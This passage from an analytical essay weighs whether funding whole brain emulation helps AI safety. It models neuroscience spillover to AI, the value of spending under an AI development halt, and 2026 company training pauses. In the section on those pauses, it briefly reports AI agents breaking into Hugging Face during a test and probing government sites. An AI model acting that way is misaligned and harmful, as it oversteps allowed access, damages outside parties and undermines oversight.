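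In the earlier model of diverted spending, moving $100 million out of AI delays it by about two hours. The central estimate of spillover is that it speeds AI up by about 18 hours. Even the low estimate is roughly twice the delay, although the diversion model's assumptions favour diversion. On these figures, emulation research would speed AI up slightly overall. If neuroscience contributes nothing to AI, AI arrives about two hours late.

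At this scale neither effect matters much. If both grew in proportion to spending, a $10 billion programme would speed AI up by about eleven weeks and delay it by about nine days. But $10 billion is several years' worth of all relevant neuroscience spending, so there is little reason to assume the effects would stay proportional. Returns might fall as the easy discoveries ran out, or rise sharply as researchers neared a working brain model.

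### Why the record says little about a nearly finished emulation

tsvibt doesn't dispute that little has flowed from neuroscience to AI. The explanation offered in the post is that neuroscience is hard and hasn't got very far, so there has not been much for AI developers to take. The historical record therefore covers a period in which no partial emulation of the kind tsvibt fears existed, and it can't tell us what developers would do with a good model of how a mouse learns.

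This protects the argument but also weakens it, because tsvibt could count any help to AI from brain research as support and put any lack of help down to the research not having gone far enough yet. The argument does make one prediction that could be checked over time, which is that AI developers should use more from models of animal brains as those models improve. If somebody emulated a mouse brain and AI companies found nothing useful in it, that would count heavily against the fear of spillover.

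The timing of AI matters at least as much. Results from emulation research can speed up AI only if they arrive before human-level AI does. If human-level AI arrives in 2033, hardly any of the dangerous partial emulations will exist by then, and spillover will be close to zero. Spillover becomes a serious possibility if human-level AI takes until the 2050s. Most of emulation's chance of coming first also lies in those cases, so the main benefit and the main harm of pushing for emulation occur in much the same futures.

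AI would probably be slow in those futures because the current methods had stopped improving, as in the scenario for which Koene recommends emulation. New ideas would then be scarce, and an insight from the brain would be worth much more than it has been while developers could make progress by building larger systems. An average from the recent past is therefore likely to be too low for the cases that matter. Nobody knows how much too low, but the

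 answer affects the decision a great deal, because the earlier worked example was so sensitive to the harm done by a failed push.

Flourish and Astera Neuro may provide some evidence sooner. Together they have perhaps a billion dollars to look for the brain's learning rules, which tsvibt hopes nobody will find. If they produce a learning method that AI companies adopt, the case for keeping emulation research away from those rules will become much stronger. Failure would be harder to interpret, because they might have lacked the data that a large emulation programme would collect.

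## Investment models: what spending on emulation buys, with and without a halt to AI

Emulation is most likely to arrive before advanced AI if AI progress is slow. A technical obstacle could slow progress, or governments could halt AI development. Several writers now think emulation would matter only if there were a halt.

The original plan was for emulation to overtake AI, so nobody had to stop building AI. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) asked which approaches to emulation "could safely be advanced soon enough to matter" if human-level AI was near. Three other sources treat a slowdown in AI as a condition for emulation rather than a result of it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* sees no role for emulation if AI companies carry on freely, since emulations would arrive late and AI would outclass them. *Scanless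 Whole Brain Emulation*, a speculative proposal to simulate a brain without scanning one, depends on a long pause in work on superintelligence. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* would fund emulation once governments have banned AGI research.

### The chance of finishing before a halt collapses

The memo examines how much $100 million spent on emulation before human-level AI would help if governments then halted further AI development. Researchers would use the AI that already existed to build an emulation in *T* months, and they would have to finish before the halt collapsed.

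If the halt has the same chance *h* of collapsing every month, it survives for *T* months with probability e^(−*hT*). A programme that saves Δ months raises the probability of finishing in time to e^(−*h*(*T* − Δ)). For small Δ, the difference is

gain ≈ *h*Δe^(−*hT*).

The spending helps only if the halt collapses during the months that the spending saves. If the halt lasts a century, emulation arrives in time even without the spending, and if the halt collapses within weeks, emulation is late even with the spending. The gain is largest when the halt's expected length, 1/*h*, equals *T*, the time emulation takes to build. The gain is then Δ/(e*T*), where Δ is the time saved. The author uses Δ = 0.3 months and *T* = 12 months, which gives 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%.

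A real halt is unlikely to have the ideal length, so the author lowers this figure to 0.3%. The formula gives 0.3% for a halt expected to last either about three and a half months or about seven years.

### From months saved to risk reduced

The author gives a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people provide a safety benefit nobody could get more cheaply. If they are, there is a further 10% chance that international politics allows a halt. Together these make a 1% chance of a useful halt. Getting emulations in time is then assumed to cut existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) by 10 percentage points. That is 1,000 basis points, a basis point being a hundredth of a percentage point. The result for $100 million is

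0.003 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points,

or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. Put another way, $100 million lowers the chance of catastrophe by three in a million.

The 0.3 months is a guess at how many months the whole field's earlier work would save, multiplied by a guess at the share of that work the $100 million pays for. If human-level AI is ten years away, the author expects the field to spend $600 million and save two months. The extra $100 million is about 15% of the new total, so it saves 0.3 months. If human-level AI is three years away, the $100 million is half of all spending, but the field saves only half a month. The savings are small because the author expects human-level AI to redo most of the earlier work, and because the hardest step, learning the brain's update rules, probably needs AI of nearly that level.

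The memo's appendix on costs suggests a way to check this. To learn the rules, researchers would grow neurons, stimulate them and read out their molecular state, which destroys the cells. At large scale each measurement might cost $30 to $100, and a million would cost about $100 million. The human brain has roughly 100 to 1,000 types of neuron that differ in which genes are active, so a million measurements would provide 1,000 to 10,000 per type, about as many as researchers have used to model a single signalling pathway in detail. A million might be enough if each type follows its own simple rules. If the rules depend heavily on context, researchers could need 100 million measurements, at a cost of $5 billion to $10 billion.

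A good dataset might spare later researchers one batch of experiments, which takes one to three months just to grow. If it saved two months, the memo's figure of 0.3 months would imply a 15% chance that the dataset is usable. That seems fair, since nobody has yet tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron.

### Changing the inputs

The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Risk reduction per $1 billion |
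|---|---|
| None | 0.3 basis points |
| The halt has the ideal expected length | 0.9 basis points |
| The chance of a useful halt is 10%, not 1% | 3 basis points |
| Emulation takes 36 months to build, not 12 | 0.1 basis points |
| The programme costs $10 million, not $100 million | 1.5 basis points |
| The programme costs $1 billion, not $100 million | 0.05 basis points |

If the chance that emulations are useful stays at 10%, the third row requires a 100% chance of a halt.

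The last two rows come from the memo, whose author thinks $10 million saves 0.15 months and $1 billion saves 0.5 months. The returns on additional money fall faster than the averages suggest. The first $10 million reduces risk by 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, the next $90 million by about 0.17, and the next $900 million by about 0.02. A field this small can't use a sudden billion dollars well, because new laboratories take years to build. On these figures, the case for a small programme is much stronger than for a crash programme.

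The row for a longer build time assumes that the programme still saves only 0.3 months, which may be too pessimistic. The largest possible gain depends on the ratio of Δ to *T*, which is the fraction of the work that early spending removes. This fraction could be larger if the halt began before human-level AI existed, because no AI would be available to redo everything. Suppose emulation took 20 years under such a halt and early spending saved one of those years. The gain could reach nearly 2%, twice the memo's maximum, but only if the halt was expected to last about 20 years.

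Some supporters of emulation argue on similar grounds for training researchers now, so that they are ready to use a short or fragile pause. An indefinite pause would leave time to build the field from nothing.

### Spending without a halt

The memo's figure does not count the chance that emulation comes first without any halt. In the earlier race model, that chance was 4% if the median date for human-level AI is 2033, and 32% if it is 2050. Bringing every emulation date forward by a year would raise the 4% by about 0.4 percentage points and the 32% by about 0.9.

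Suppose $100 million brings emulation forward by one month, and that arriving first cuts risk from 20% to 12.6%, as in the earlier worked example. The spending then reduces risk by 0.25 to 0.57 basis points, roughly 8 to 19 times the memo's 0.03. The one-month figure is invented and probably generous, since $100 million is well under 1% of what a human emulation might cost. But a speedup of two to four days would be enough to match the memo's figure.

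So it isn't obvious that most of the value of spending on emulation depends on a halt to AI. That depends on how sure one is that human-level AI will arrive before 2045, the earliest date for emulation in the race model. The memo's author expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, and so has good reason to ignore the possibility that emulation arrives first without a halt, but someone who takes the surveys with later forecasts seriously does not have good reason to ignore it.

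### Adding diversion and spillover

The 0.3 figure excludes both diversion and spillover. The author separately estimates spillover at about a day and calls it "essentially negligible", but three in a million is also very small.

On the earlier estimates of spillover and diversion, $100 million makes human-level AI arrive about 16 hours sooner overall. If an extra year to prepare would lower the risk by one percentage point, losing 16 hours would raise it by about 0.18 basis points, six times the benefit calculated in the memo. The harm and benefit would cancel if an extra year lowered the risk by only about 0.16 percentage points. People who want a halt presumably think a year would lower it by more than that, so on their assumptions the memo's $100 million probably does net harm, unless the benefit from the race route is as large as the invented example suggests.

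If spillover is zero and every dollar comes out of AI spending, diversion delays AI by about two hours. At the same rate, that delay is worth about 0.02 basis points, which would add two-thirds to the benefit. But nearly all of the money would come from elsewhere, so the actual gain would be much smaller.

Spillover could also weaken the halt. tsvibt argues that long pauses are hard to sustain partly because people can discover new AI algorithms through theory and small experiments, which are difficult to track. On this view, emulation research would be "a kind of covert AGI algorithms research" that weakens the pause.

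In the model, this means a higher *h*. The chance of finishing in time depends only on *h* multiplied by the build time, so a programme that shortens a 12-month build by 0.3 months, or 2.5%, doesn't improve that chance if it also makes collapse 2.5% more likely each month. A rise that small, from 8.3% to 8.5%, would be impossible to detect. The programme could also lower *h*, because governments might keep a ban in place for longer if an approved emulation programme gave them something to wait for.

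A halt would also change diversion. AI researchers would be looking for work, and an emulation project could hire them without outbidding AI companies. But they are also the people most likely to notice when a finding about the brain would improve an AI system.

The model has too many guessed inputs to settle whether emulation deserves funding. The memo's answer multiplies four main guesses: the gain in timing, the usefulness of emulations, the chance of a halt and the size of the stake. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction and the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of nine, or by a factor of 81 if all the errors are in the same direction. The comparisons between terms are more reliable. Whatever the chance of a halt, early spending is useless if the halt is far too short, and a benefit this small can't be weighed without the spillover.

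### How the pauses of 2026 compare

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments.

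OpenAI paused training again in September. It would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026). Other companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that month (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*), and Google announced a new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon (9to5Google, 2026, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*).

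These pauses show that companies will stop when their own systems misbehave, and a worse incident might produce a longer and wider stop. But each company paused to fix particular faults and planned to resume. Emulation requires everyone to stop for at least as long as it takes to build. A halt expected to last three months has less than a 2% chance of lasting twelve months.

Most current proposals aim to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the first step, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026). But in February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards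 were inadequate, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026).

Governments have not gone as far. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls and external auditors. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the two countries have agreed to talk, which is far short of a treaty. None of this makes the memo's 10% chance of a halt look clearly too low.

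Slower AI progress could still matter a great deal for emulation. In the race model, moving the median date for AI from 2033 to 2040 raises emulation's chance of coming first from 4% to 17%. An emulation programme would have to bring its dates forward by about 14 years to raise the chance as much. Someone who wants emulation to come first may therefore achieve more by working to slow AI than by funding brain research.

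### Rival uses for a long pause

*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* offers a plan for a much longer pause. Its author, who claims no expertise, would grow a simulated brain from the embryo onwards. Researchers would begin with simulations of chemistry, fit them to laboratory data, and train an AI model to imitate them with less computation. They would use such models to simulate proteins, then the structures inside cells, whole cells, and finally a developing nervous system. They would simulate roundworms first, partly to avoid creating simulated people who suffer.

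The author reasons that simulating development might not be much harder, because a useful emulation already has to model how adult neurons form and prune connections. A simulation built from millions of identical parts needs less data than one that fits each neuron separately.

Emulation would require a formidable amount of computing. The memo cites a simulation of one signalling pathway in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a synapse. Ten seconds of activity took about 2,400 processor-core hours to simulate. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* relies on AI to find shortcuts, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did in predicting how proteins fold. A commenter objected that a general halt to AI would also stop AlphaFold's successors. The author replied that the halt should cover only general-purpose language models above a certain capability. This is sensible, but inspectors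 would then have to tell permitted AI research from forbidden research.

The larger problem is that the method would create a new person instead of copying an existing brain. It therefore isn't an emulation in the usual sense, and it loses the part of the safety argument that relies on copying a trusted adult with a known record. The simulated child would also have to grow up, and twenty years of subjective life at twice human speed would take ten years and cost about $3.5 billion at current chip prices.

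A pause that long would also allow time for human intelligence enhancement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban on superintelligence, favour using the time to make people more capable before anyone tries to align such an AI. Enhancement can be done by uploading or by genetic methods, which leave intelligence in biological brains. Genetic methods create no software versions of working brain parts that AI developers could use, which is one reason tsvibt welcomes neuroscience that might help with enhancement but opposes emulation research.

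In the comments on tsvibt's post, Steven Byrnes doubts that enhancement would change the overall balance, because cleverer people would be better at building dangerous AI as well as at making AI safe. The same objection applies to emulated researchers. Another commenter prefers emulation because it can be tested sooner. Researchers could run many tests on an emulated mouse straight away, but would wait years to learn how an enhanced child had turned out. The commenter adds that even if enhancement came first, we would probably want the enhanced people to work on accurate emulation before AGI.

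The choice between emulation and enhanced children depends largely on when the halt begins. If human-level AI already exists and can help, an emulation might be ready in a year or so, long before any enhanced child could do research. If the halt begins earlier, both routes probably need 20 years or more. A halt has an even chance of lasting 20 years only if its risk of collapse stays below about 3.4% a year. Over that time, there would also be many more opportunities for emulation research to leak something useful to people trying to break the halt.
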